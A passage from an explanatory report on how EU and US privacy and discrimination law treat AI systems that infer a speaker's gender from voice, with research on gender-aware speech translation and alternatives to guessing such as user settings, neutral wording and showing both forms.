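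The Act also makes it easier to check systems for bias. Gender is not a special category of data, so a company can collect gender labels for an audit under ordinary GDPR rules. Special categories such as ethnic origin and health are harder to collect, but the new Article 4a exceptionally permits companies to use them to detect and correct bias. It covers providers and users of AI systems generally, whereas the old provision covered only providers of high-risk systems. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls detecting and correcting bias a "substantial public interest". The company must show that no other data, including synthetic data, would be enough. It must also restrict access to the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias. The Act requires checks for bias only in high-risk systems, so a translation company that never compares its results for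 women and men does not violate the Act.

### Equality law and accurate statistics

The AI Act allows the hiring tool on the market, subject to conditions, but equality law makes its treatment of applicants illegal. Directive 2006/54 prohibits employers from treating an applicant less favourably because of sex, unless the job genuinely requires a man or a woman, as some acting roles do. An employer cannot defend the tool by showing that women leave the job more often.

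The Court of Justice ruled on the use of such statistics in *Test-Achats* (C-236/09) in 2011. Directive 2004/113, on goods and services, barred insurers from using sex to set premiums and benefits, but let member states keep the practice where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Young men, for example, paid more for car insurance because they had more accidents. A Belgian consumer association and two individuals challenged the exception. The Court struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012, because an exception without a time limit worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment.

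The Court did not question the statistics, and its reasoning did not establish a general ban on predicting things from sex. But the ruling had a broad effect on insurance. An insurer may not ask for a customer's sex to set a price, so it gains no legal advantage by inferring it from a phone call. The Commission's guidance after the ruling still allowed factors that correlate with sex, such as the size of a car's engine, if they are true risk factors in their own right. The pitch of a driver's voice seems unlikely to be one. In the Loomis case, a Wisconsin court took nearly the opposite approach, accepting a tool's use of gender partly because it made the scores more accurate.

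Directive 2004/113 would also apply to the call centre if women callers waited longer or reached less experienced staff. However, the directive excludes the content of media and advertising, so it would not stop a company from playing different adverts to men and women after hearing their voices. The company would still have to give notice under the AI Act and find a lawful ground under the GDPR.

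The directive might even prohibit defaulting to masculine forms. It bans indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. A woman paying for a service like the model that Bansal and colleagues started with, which nearly always used masculine forms, could argue that the company is selling her a worse product. The company might reply that it ignores the voice to protect privacy, but it would have to show that this was necessary, and a setting that lets users choose their own forms would protect privacy equally well. No court seems to have decided such a case.

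EU sex discrimination law also gives transgender people some protection. The Court of Justice held in *P v S* (C-13/94, 1996) that dismissing someone because of gender reassignment is sex discrimination.

### Titles, corrections and automated decisions

Two recent judgments on the GDPR come closer to voice systems than the insurance case. In *Mousse* (C-394/23), decided in January 2025, a French association complained that the railway company SNCF Connect made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying tickets online. The company said it needed the title to address customers properly. The Court held that a title was not objectively indispensable to a contract for rail transport, because the company could use a greeting that does not depend on gender. A legitimate interest might justify collecting titles, but only if the company told customers about that interest, used no more data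 than strictly necessary, and did not put them at risk of discrimination, for instance over gender identity.

A voice assistant that infers a caller's gender to say "sir" or "madam" would struggle to pass this test. It could use a neutral greeting, as the railway could, and it takes the information without asking. Translation is a better case, because an Italian sentence with *nato* or *nata* ("born") needs a masculine or feminine form, and the user has ordered a faithful translation. The Court's question about alternatives still applies, so if a neutral phrase would do just as well, or the app could ask once and remember the answer, a developer would find it harder to argue that inferring gender from the voice was indispensable.

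*Deldits* (C-247/23), decided in March 2025, concerned a transgender man, an Iranian refugee whom Hungary's asylum authority had registered as female. He asked the authority to correct the entry under Article 16 of the GDPR, which gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. It refused because he had not proved that he had had surgery. The Court held that whether data are accurate depends on the purpose for which an organisation collected them. It also held that the authority had to correct an inaccurate entry and could not demand proof of surgery. The authority could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, so the judgment does not make a person's word conclusive in every official register.

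A translation app stores a speaker's gender to choose the grammatical forms the speaker uses, and the speaker's own statement seems to be all the evidence the app could reasonably require. *Deldits* therefore supports the rule that a declaration should override a classifier. The judgment helps less when a model infers gender afresh from each sentence and keeps no record, because there is nothing in a database to correct. Users of such a system may need a setting for their gender more than a right of rectification.

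Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Rejecting a job applicant is significant enough, but choosing a gendered word ending or a phone queue rarely will be. There are exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent, usually with a right to have a person review the decision. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment (C-634/21), about a German credit agency, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if others rely on it heavily. Article 22 can therefore still apply when a recruiter simply follows a tool's ranking.

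### Five voice systems compared

The table applies these rules as they stood in early December 2026. It uses the narrower reading in the Commission's draft guidelines, and the call-centre entry for gender would change under the wider reading.

| System | AI Act category | Duty to inform under Article 50(3) | Main limits in other EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation app that uses the voice to choose *nato* or *nata* | Probably not categorisation; a separate gender classifier would need the ancillary exception | Probably none, unless a separate classifier fails the exception | GDPR: lawful ground, least data necessary, correction of stored gender |
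| Call centre that sends women and men to different teams | Biometric categorisation, not high-risk | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | *Mousse* test of necessity; equality law if one group gets worse service |
| Hiring tool that scores male-sounding voices higher | High-risk as a recruitment tool; duties from 2 December 2027 | Only if it sorts applicants by gender | Directive 2006/54 forbids the unequal scoring; GDPR Article 22 |
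| Call-centre software that detects customers' anger | High-risk as emotion recognition; duties from 2 December 2027 | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | GDPR: lawful ground, least data necessary |
| Software that infers sexual orientation from the voice | Banned since 2 February 2025 | Notice cannot make it legal | GDPR Article 9 |

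## What does United States law say?

The United States has no general federal law on personal data or AI comparable to the GDPR or the AI Act. Biometric privacy statutes in a few states restrict the collection of data that can identify a person. When software estimates from a voice that a caller is a woman, the estimate doesn't identify her, so these statutes mostly don't cover it. Discrimination law restricts treating people differently because of their sex, so it covers what a company does with the estimate. But the person affected has to prove that the estimate influenced the decision, which is hard when the software never displays it.

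### The Illinois consent rule

The best-known biometric statute is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008. Before a private company collects someone's biometric identifier, it must tell them in writing, state the purpose and how long it will keep the data, and obtain a written release. People can sue without waiting for a regulator. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, a company owes $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Lawyers can combine thousands of such claims in a class action. A 2024 amendment limits the total by counting repeated collections from one person by the same method as a single violation. McGuireWoods' *Seventh Circuit Delivers Major Win for Businesses* reports that a federal appeals court applied that limit to cases already pending in April 2026.

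The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10* defines biometric identifiers as retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It excludes "demographic data" and physical descriptions such as height and weight. A bare record that a speaker is female looks like demographic data. The Act also excludes information that a health provider captures from a patient, so it probably would not cover a clinic's voice test for Parkinson's disease. Government agencies are exempt too, so a city council that used the hiring tool would not be covered.

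An employer can satisfy the Act with a release that an employee signs "as a condition of employment", so Illinois law accepts consent even from employees who would lose the job by refusing.

### What counts as a voiceprint

The Act does not define "voiceprint". In *Carpenter v. McDonald's*, a federal judge in Illinois consulted a legal dictionary, which defines it as a pattern made by a machine that measures vocal sounds to identify a speaker. The judge also cited the Illinois attorney general's view that a simple recording of a voice is not a voiceprint.

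Shannon Carpenter ordered food from an automated voice assistant at a McDonald's drive-through in Lombard, Illinois, in early 2020. He alleged that the software extracted the pitch, volume and duration of customers' speech and their age, gender, accent and nationality, and that McDonald's used voiceprints and licence plates to recognise returning customers. The company replied that its software only worked out what people were ordering.

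In January 2022 the judge let the main claim proceed (FindLaw, *Carpenter v. McDonald's Corporation*). He wrote that characteristics such as pitch, accent, gender and age are not, individually, biometric identifiers, because none of them can single out one person. The claim survived because Carpenter also alleged that McDonald's recognised individual customers. A complaint only that the assistant had guessed his gender would apparently have failed. The judge added that collecting a voiceprint without consent breaks the law even if the company never uses it to identify anyone.

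No court decided what the McDonald's software did. The company moved for summary judgment, arguing that its system recognised speech but could not recognise speakers, and the two sides soon agreed to dismiss the case, according to *McDonald's obtains dismissal after moving for summary judgment on BIPA claims* (2023) by Jones Day, the law firm that represented McDonald's.

A simple calculation supports the judge's view of single traits. Illinois has about 12.7 million residents, so identifying one of them takes at least 24 independent yes-or-no facts, each halving the remaining group (2²³ is 8.4 million and 2²⁴ is 16.8 million). Gender is one such fact. A speech model's internal states contain hundreds of numbers for each moment of the recording and may well supply the rest. So a crude rule that sorts callers by pitch probably needs no consent in Illinois, while a more accurate neural network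 might, but only because it also captures enough other detail to recognise the speaker.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached a similar conclusion about faces in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). Facebook had created "face signatures", strings of numbers representing faces, from photos that Clayton Zellmer's friends had uploaded. The court held that the Illinois Act protects people who have never used a service, but covers only data capable of identifying them. Zellmer argued that the signatures could predict a person's gender. In a passage quoted in Goldman's *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), the court answered that this narrows the possible matches to about half the population and so identifies no one. It also noted that the predictions were not always right, since one had matched Zellmer to a woman. Critics of automatic gender recognition would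 count that error as a harm, but in this case it weakened his claim.

### The 2026 lawsuits

The most important pending case on voices is *Delgado v. Meta*. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois resident, used Facebook Messenger to dictate texts, send voice messages and make calls. She alleges that Meta obtained her voiceprint without the required notice and release. Meta says it holds ordinary recordings and never used them to identify her.

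In May 2026 Judge Susan Illston refused to rule for Meta without a trial. Barnes & Thornburg quote her as writing that the Act "applies if it could", meaning if Meta could identify Delgado from her voice data, whether or not it did. The evidence that Meta could do so included links between recordings and accounts, and software that matches data to probable users. The judge also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint exists only if the user has enrolled a voice sample. She found only that a jury could conclude Meta collected voiceprints, not that it did. In July she refused Meta permission to appeal immediately because she thought *Zellmer* had already settled the legal standard, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026).

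Meta has a serious objection to this reading. MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026) reports that Meta asked whether a recording becomes a voiceprint merely because the company could convert it into other data that, combined with still more data, would identify the speaker. If it does, the law might cover almost any large company that stores customers' calls, since such a company could obtain speaker-recognition software, and the attorney general's distinction between recordings and voiceprints would mean little. Delgado can reply that the test in *Zellmer* was what the data made possible, not what Meta chose to do with it. Judge Illston declined to say when a recording becomes a voiceprint. A company's duty to ask for consent may therefore depend on whether it could identify the speaker from a recording, not on whether it estimates the speaker's gender.

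Two lawsuits against Walmart concern phone calls to its shops. Amber Smith sued in July 2026 over three calls, according to the AI Incident Database's *Walmart's AI Voice System Allegedly Collected Illinois Callers' Biometric Voiceprints Without Consent* (2026). Carol Krupke and Jeanne Thomas sued separately in August. They allege that Walmart's software turns callers' pitch, cadence and tone into a mathematical template and also tracks frustration and urgency in their voices. Callers hear that Walmart may record their voice "for business purposes, including fraud prevention". The two women say this is not the written notice and release that Illinois requires. Walmart's privacy policy mentions collecting voiceprints when customers ask for service, according to TechRepublic's *Walmart Accused of Creating Voiceprints From Customer Service Calls* (2026). Neither suit seems to have produced a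 ruling yet.

The emotion-tracking allegation in the Walmart cases is relevant because inferring frustration from a voice is legally much like inferring gender. Under the reasoning in *Carpenter* and *Zellmer*, neither inference would require consent unless it involved a template that could identify the caller. The European AI Act, by contrast, classifies emotion recognition itself as high-risk.

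Other suits challenge how companies build speech models. Yelovets's *When a voice becomes data* reports that Illinois voice professionals filed nine related cases in May 2026, alleging that AI developers had derived voiceprints from publicly available recordings. By August, Google and Meta had asked judges to dismiss the claims against them, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). If the claims succeed, developers who train speech translation models on recorded talks might need releases from any Illinois speakers, regardless of how the finished model handles gender.

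### Where the privacy statutes stop

Some uses of true voiceprints fall outside the Illinois Act. In *G.T. v. Samsung*, a federal appeals court held that a company does not collect biometric data just by supplying software that creates and keeps it on the user's own phone, according to Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026). The same reasoning could apply to a translation app that did all its processing on the phone. The Act also exempts financial institutions covered by federal financial privacy law, as Dorsey & Whitney explain. In August 2026 the same court extended this exemption to a company that supplied voice-identification technology to a financial planning firm, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's case summary, *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026).

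Texas law also lists voiceprints as biometric identifiers, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle claims under that law, according to Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), from one of the voice professionals' suits. Washington's 2017 biometric law excludes audio recordings and data generated from them, so it is even less likely to cover recorded interview answers. Elsewhere, accepting a website's terms may count as consent. In September 2026 a federal judge dismissed a Californian's claim that Meta had broken an anti-hacking law by taking his voiceprint, because he had accepted Meta's terms of service, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026).

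### Why accurate statistics don't justify using sex

Discrimination law concerns how a company treated someone, so it applies whether or not the software could identify them. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to disadvantage people because of their sex. An employer who openly uses sex as an input commits disparate treatment, meaning intentional discrimination, even if the employer has no hostility toward women.

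The leading case on statistics is *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average and so draw pensions for longer. The Supreme Court accepted that the average was true but ruled against the department because Title VII protects individuals, and many women do not live as long as the average man. On the same reasoning, an employer could not score a woman lower because women leave the job more often than men, even if its figures were accurate. The *Loomis* ruling, which accepted a risk score that used gender, concerned sentencing and due process, not Title VII.

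Title VII has a narrow exception for jobs that require a man or a woman. Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to make clear that business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination. The same amendments forbid employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by sex. An employer who followed Kleinberg and colleagues' advice and set separate cut-offs for men and women in a hiring test would therefore probably break the law.

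The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies a similar rule to lenders. Regulation B, which implements it, bars them from considering sex when they evaluate an applicant's creditworthiness. The regulation lets a statistically sound scoring system use an applicant's age, as long as it does not count being elderly against them, but it makes no such allowance for sex. A lender's phone assistant therefore could not lower a caller's credit score for sounding female, even if women defaulted more often. Many lenders are exempt from the Illinois Act, so the Equal Credit Opportunity Act may be the only one of the two laws that protects the caller.

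Title VII also covers some judgements about how a voice should sound. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), an accounting firm had refused a woman a partnership, and a colleague's advice to her had included to "talk more femininely". The Supreme Court treated decisions based on such stereotypes as sex discrimination. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), it held that firing someone for being transgender is also discrimination because of sex. An employer whose tool penalised a woman for a low voice could therefore face a claim, even if the tool scored women as well as men on average.

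### Unintended effects and federal policy

Disparate impact, the other main kind of discrimination claim, concerns a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group, such as a minimum height that excludes far more women than men. The claimant doesn't have to prove intent, but she must show that a particular practice caused the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. If it does, she still wins if the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative that does less harm. Accuracy matters more here than in disparate treatment, because an employer may be able to defend a tool that predicts good work.

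Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles complaints under Title VII, had already removed its guidance on AI in hiring, and it told staff to close, by the end of September 2025, charges that rested only on disparate impact. Workers can still sue on their own, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

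Borrowers have weaker protection. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact, and the rule against it rests mainly on Regulation B. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes that regulation, moved to remove the rule. If the rule is removed, a lender's voice system that happened to score women lower would be much harder to challenge than one that openly used sex.

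### State rules on automated decisions

California's rules are the most specific about voices. Since October 2025 its employment regulations have covered automated systems that analyse an applicant's voice in online interviews. Under them, judging tone of voice may discriminate by gender, race, national origin or disability. The regulations also cover proxies, defined as characteristics closely correlated with a protected trait, and average pitch fits that definition well. Employers must keep the data from automated systems for four years, so a rejected applicant can ask for it in court.

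California's privacy agency has separate rules. From January 2027, businesses that let software replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in hiring must tell applicants beforehand and explain the decision on request. People can opt out in some cases, but an employer need not offer this if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate. Businesses must also assess the risks before using personal data to train technology that profiles people by their physical characteristics. The agency's definition of such profiling includes analysis of vocal intonation, and can cover software that estimates a trait without identifying the speaker if the data can be linked to a particular person. The requirement closes part of the gap, but it does not ban such software or require the speaker's consent.

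Illinois has two further laws. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment or hiring, even unintentionally, and has required them to tell people when they use AI for those purposes. Another law, in force since 2020, requires employers to explain how AI will analyse a video interview, including the general types of characteristics it uses, and to obtain consent first. That law covers video, so an employer that collected only sound could argue that it does not apply.

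Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. The legislature postponed it to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law relies mainly on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones, and letting them correct their data and ask for human review. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids building or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent.

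### Proving a case against the hiring tool

Suppose a woman applies for a job in Illinois by recording answers to interview questions. A speech model turns the recording into internal states, and its last layer produces a score from 0 to 100. The model learned from past hiring decisions and encodes gender, but it outputs only the score. Applicants need 60 to reach the next stage, and she gets 57.

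Under the Illinois biometric law, she would have to show that the tool collected data that could identify her and that she had not signed a release. Proving that it inferred her gender would not help her. Her expert could test whether the model's internal states for two of her recordings match each other better than they match other speakers' states. The employer might answer that the tool deletes the states at once, as Facebook deleted its face signatures in *Zellmer*. Deletion would not help the employer if the data could have identified her while it existed.

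To prove disparate treatment, she must first show that her sex affected the score. She could test this by resynthesising her answers in a male-sounding voice, shifting pitch and formants but keeping the words and timing, and having them scored again. This fits the test for causation in *Bostock*, which the Supreme Court described as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. A rise in her score from 57 to 64 would be strong evidence, particularly if other women's scores also rose and men's scores fell when their voices were made to sound female. Recovering "female" from the model's states with a probe would not be enough, because a model can encode gender without using it.

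The employer could reply that the tool responds to the sound of a voice and not to sex, since women with deep voices score well. The woman suing would also have to prove intent, which is harder. A tool with a field marked "sex" treats women differently on its face. It remains largely unsettled whether the same is true of an association that a model learned without anyone's knowledge. Her best evidence would be an internal audit showing that the employer knew about the problem and kept using the tool. Even that might not be enough, because the Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, a 1979 constitutional case, that foreseeing harm to women is not the same as intending it.

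Disparate impact fits this tool better, because she would not need to prove what the model encoded. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply, and the tool passes 120 men (30%) and 84 women (21%). Women's pass rate is 70% of men's, below the 80% that federal agencies adopted as a rule of thumb in 1978. If the true pass rates were equal, the expected chance variation in the difference would be about

√(0.255 × 0.745 × (1/400 + 1/400)) = 0.031

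where 0.255 is the pass rate for everyone together. The actual difference of 0.09 is 2.9 times that, and courts have generally treated more than two or three times as significant. Title VII usually requires her to identify the particular practice that caused the gap, but it lets her challenge a whole process whose parts cannot be separated for analysis, which may well describe a neural network. The employer would then have to show that the score predicts performance in the job. Similarity to people whom it hired in the past would be weak proof of that. She could also ask why it did not score the transcripts instead.

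The same tool at a small firm might never face a successful claim. If 40 men and 40 women applied and 12 men and 8 women passed, women's pass rate would be only 67% of men's, but the difference would be about 1.0 times the expected chance variation. The company that sells the tool has results from many employers, and pooling them might reveal the pattern. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could sue the software supplier on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent.

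## What can a system do instead of guessing?

A translation app choosing between *nato* and *nata* has alternatives to relying on the speaker's voice. It can ask the speaker, or guess and let the speaker correct it. It can avoid the choice by wording the Italian neutrally or showing both versions, or decline to choose when the evidence is poor. Most research on these options concerns translation, where the right answer is the form the speaker would have used.

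### Asking the speaker

The founding experiment is in *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*, which labelled 2,294 TED speakers by the pronouns in their online biographies. It tested how much a direct speech translation system improves when it receives the speaker's gender along with the audio. The strong base model received only the audio. It learned first by imitating a text translation program, then from human translations alone. Through imitation, it picked up the program's tendency to default to masculine forms. After that stage it got only 20.85% of women's forms right in Italian, and the final stage raised this to 33.62%.

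The researchers then supplied the speaker's gender in two ways. In the first, a single model received a tag, a learned vector meaning "she" or "he", with each recording. They tried the tag in three places, and it worked best at the start of the translation. In the second, they fine-tuned one copy of the base model only on women's talks and another only on men's, and sent each recording to the copy that matched the speaker's pronouns. The table gives the English–Italian results for sentences in which only the speaker's gender determines the form.

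| System | Accuracy, all | Women's forms | Men's forms | Translation quality (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text translation program, no audio | 51.45% | 16.23% | 88.49% | 33.59 |
| Base model, audio only | 56.26% | 33.62% | 80.45% | 27.51 |
| Single model with a tag | 66.81% | 69.83% | 63.72% | 26.17 |
| Two specialised models | 87.02% | 79.84% | 95.05% | 27.79 |

The specialised models raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points in Italian and 30 in French (from 56.24% to 86.45%), and overall translation quality did not change significantly. The tagged model doubled accuracy for women but lowered it for men by 17 points in Italian. The researchers suggest that the tags' random starting values disrupted the base model's tendency to use masculine forms without replacing it with anything as reliable. The drawback of the specialised models is that a developer has to train and maintain two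 of them.

In these tests the tag always agreed with the voice, so some of the gain could have come from models that learned to use the voice better. The swapped-tag test described earlier separates the effect of the tag from that of the voice by giving each recording the wrong tag. The specialised models mostly followed the tag, but less reliably when a man's voice had a feminine tag. Accuracy on feminine forms was then 64.57% in Italian and 59.69% in French, down from 79.84% and 79.32% with women's voices. Accuracy on masculine forms hardly changed when the voice was a woman's (94.24%, against 95.05% for men's voices).

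The base model's masculine default probably explains much of this asymmetry, since a man's voice and the default both favour *nato*. The voice may not account for the whole 15-point drop, because the two tests also differed in what the speakers were talking about. The swapped test used the men's sentences and the ordinary test used the women's.

Even with the correct tag, some words had the wrong gender. When a woman called herself "a researcher, a professor", both gender-aware systems wrote the feminine *chercheuse* but the masculine *professeur*, the same kind of split that Fucci and colleagues later found in Italian. Words within a single phrase always agreed with one another, but words that grammar does not link could differ, because the system still chose the gender word by word.

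Many newer translation systems are language models, which can take a request for a particular gender in ordinary words. Developers can accidentally weaken this ability when they train a model further. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, on a million English–Spanish sentence pairs. They then asked it in writing for the opposite gender to the one the English sentence suggested, so a model that ignored the request would fail. Translation quality rose by one point on the COMET scale, but compliance with the requests dropped by more than 30 percentage points, to 17.8%.

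Adding 800 examples of gender requests to the training data, along with 800 general ones, brought compliance to 77.9%, but the improvement depended on wording. When the added examples worded the requests differently from the test, the average score for gender, formality and length requests was 33.7, compared with 32.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. An app built this way might follow a choice made in its settings menu but ignore a user who typed the same request in other words. The method that best preserved the model's general abilities barely improved compliance with gender requests, so a developer has to test for it specifically.

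### Guessing, with an override

Asking everyone is a nuisance if most guesses are right, so the Microsoft model from Bansal and colleagues guesses in its "Auto" mode and lets users switch to "Masculine" or "Feminine". The mode is part of the input symbol that sets the output language. To train the model to ignore the voice when the user has chosen a gender, the researchers used GPT-4 to write feminine translations for men's recordings and masculine ones for women's. The specialised models of 2020 were not trained on such pairs.

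The paper's figure of more than 90% average accuracy belongs to a simpler model that only guesses. The model with the modes scored lower:

| Model and mode | Spanish, women | Spanish, men | Italian, women | Italian, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess only | 87.05% | 96.86% | 84.72% | 96.1% |
| Three modes, Auto | 81.1% | 91.1% | 80.6% | 90.4% |

In the modes that the user sets, accuracy over all speakers was 90.2% (Masculine) and 89.1% (Feminine) in Spanish, and 88.2% and 87.5% in Italian. Bansal and colleagues do not report the mismatched cases separately, but the averages imply a minimum accuracy for them. If about half of the checkable words came from men, a Feminine score of 89.1% means that accuracy for men's voices was at least 2 × 89.1 − 100 = 78.2%, even if it was 100% for women's. The same calculation gives 75% for Italian, against 64.57% for the specialised model in 2020. The newer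 design would probably serve a transgender woman with a low voice better, though about one form in ten would still be wrong on average.

Adding the modes lowered accuracy in Auto by 4 to 6 points, which the researchers attribute to more complex training, so people who never change the setting get worse results. Suppose the Feminine mode gets 89.1% of forms right for women in Spanish, compared with 81.1% in Auto. Then 74% of women would have to choose it for women as a group to do as well as with the model that only guesses (81.1 + 8.0 × 0.74 ≈ 87.05). If the mode reached 95% for women's voices, 43% would still have to choose it. Few users change default settings, so a company might do better to run the guessing model by default and switch to the model with modes when a user states a preference.

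### Wording that avoids the choice

A system can translate "I was born in Rome" into Italian as *La mia città natale è Roma*, "my native city is Rome", which is correct for any speaker. Systems do not do this by default. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) found that language models and translation systems systematically favored masculine forms when translating job titles from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish and French.

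Asking a language model for gender-neutral wording helps only partly. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) built a test from European Parliament debates, with 1,500 English sentences for each of four target languages (Italian, Spanish, German and Greek). Half of the sentences state someone's gender, and half leave it open. Five open language models had to label each sentence as gendered or neutral, then translate it accordingly. They labelled well, scoring between 0.88 and 0.94 out of 1. But after labelling a sentence neutral, many of them still gave it a gendered translation, often more than half the time. Neutral translations were least common in Italian and Greek. Larger models generally did better, and detailed instructions with examples helped them most.

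Savoldi and colleagues also looked at which parts of the prompt influenced the strongest model, Qwen 2.5 72B. The "neutral" label that the model had just written had about the same influence whether or not the translation came out neutral. Recognizing that a sentence calls for neutral wording and producing that wording seem to be largely separate abilities.

Gender-neutral translation is also hard for people. When three professionals per language rewrote the same 200 sentences, their wordings were identical in only 9% to 15% of cases. Some rewrites change the meaning. One Spanish version of "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law" reads *Hay pensionistas que están a favor*, "there are pensioners who are in favour", which is a weaker claim. Italian is particularly difficult because some past tenses also mark gender, so even ordinary statements such as "I went" need rephrasing.

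Most of this research concerns references to groups and other people in formal speeches, and it is unclear how well it applies to someone talking about themselves. Savoldi and colleagues count a sentence as open when its words do not reveal gender, but Bansal and colleagues usually do not count the same sentence as open when it is spoken, because they treat the voice as revealing gender. A woman who would say *sono nata* might also find a neutral paraphrase stilted.

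Non-binary speakers gain the most from neutral wording, but they do not all want the same wording. Savoldi and colleagues distinguish neutral phrasing, which avoids mentioning gender, from new word endings and pronouns that make non-binary people visible. Their prompts ruled out the new endings. Translating singular "they" is a separate problem. *FairTranslate* (2025), which presents an English–French test set, reports that models too often translate it as a plural.

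### Showing both forms

Consumer products mostly let the user choose the gender. In December 2018 Google Translate began to show feminine and masculine versions of single words translated from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. For Turkish sentences such as *o bir doktor*, it began to show both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". Before that, it translated the Turkish sentence about a doctor as masculine and the one about a nurse as feminine (Johnson, 2020, *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*). According to Google's help page, Translate now offers both versions of single words in several languages, and of short phrases and sentences in fewer.

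Sentences about several people are harder, because n people of unknown gender give 2ⁿ possible translations. "The doctor met the nurse" has four in Spanish. Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity* describes a model trained on translations that contain both forms of each gendered phrase, linked to the English word for the person concerned. The model writes one translation that includes the alternatives, and the user chooses for each person separately. Apple's Translate app has had this feature since iOS 17 for English into Spanish, French and Portuguese, but it does not yet offer neutral forms.

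A sentence in which the speaker talks only about themselves needs just two versions, however many gendered words it contains, because those words all agree with "I". An app can easily show both on a screen, but one that speaks its translation aloud would have to say *nato o nata* or keep the listener waiting while the speaker chooses.

### Declining to answer

Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, argue that a good translator should be sure of the gender when the sentence reveals it and unsure when it does not. In the second case it should ask for clarification or offer several translations. To test this, they changed one pronoun in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair", and drew 128 translations of each version. If a share p of the translations makes the mechanic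 feminine and the rest make the mechanic masculine, the uncertainty about gender is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 when all the translations agree and 1 when they split evenly. The researchers compare a clear sentence (with "she") and an open one (with "they") by

ΔH = (H_clear − H_open) / ½(H_clear + H_open)

which should be as low as possible. Its minimum is −2. Take a model that makes the mechanic feminine in 70% of translations when the pronoun is "she" and in 5% when it is "they". Then H_clear is 0.88, H_open is 0.29, and ΔH is about +1. The model is hesitant where the sentence is clear and nearly certain where it is open.

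The researchers found this pattern in existing text translation models, and high accuracy on sentences where the gender was clear did not guarantee proper uncertainty where it was ambiguous. They tested only two families of models, both several years old. Their standard also treats an even split between masculine and feminine as ideal for "they", which suits a mechanic whose gender is unknown but not one who is non-binary.

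An app that hears the speaker could guess when the voice is clear and ask when it isn't. In the Australian reading pitches, a crude dividing line at 151 Hz misclassifies about 4% of speakers. If the app instead guesses "man" below 140 Hz and "woman" above 165 Hz, and asks everyone in between, it questions about 10% of speakers and guesses wrongly for only 1.3%. Many non-binary speakers would probably be among those it asks, since their average reading pitch in the smoking study was 157 Hz. But the app would guess "man" for a transgender woman who speaks at 120 Hz without asking her, so a visible setting matters more for her than a well-placed threshold.

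Speech language models that describe a speaker need this option more than translators do, because grammar doesn't force them to name a gender. The five that Liu and colleagues tested usually named one anyway, giving a usable answer for 161 to 180 of 180 clips. The researchers suggest letting models refuse or express uncertainty, and suppressing inferences that nobody asked for.

Often the system can avoid mentioning the speaker's gender. Gendered pronouns appeared in 92% of the summaries that had to refer to the speaker in the third person, but in 5% of the models' first-person paraphrases of the same passages and in none of the translations into English. A meeting assistant could keep "I" in quotations and use the person's name elsewhere.

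### How the options compare

The accuracy figures below come from different models and tests, so only large differences mean much.

| Option | Accuracy | Effort for the user | Privacy | Non-binary speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the speaker | 80% for women and 95% for men in Italian (2020); 88–90% in user-set modes (2025) | One choice, if the speaker is there to make it | The app learns which forms the person uses | Can state a preference, but the tested systems offer only two |
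| Guess, with an override | 81% for women, 90–91% for men in Auto | None until a guess is wrong | The system infers gender from every voice | Get a masculine or feminine guess by default |
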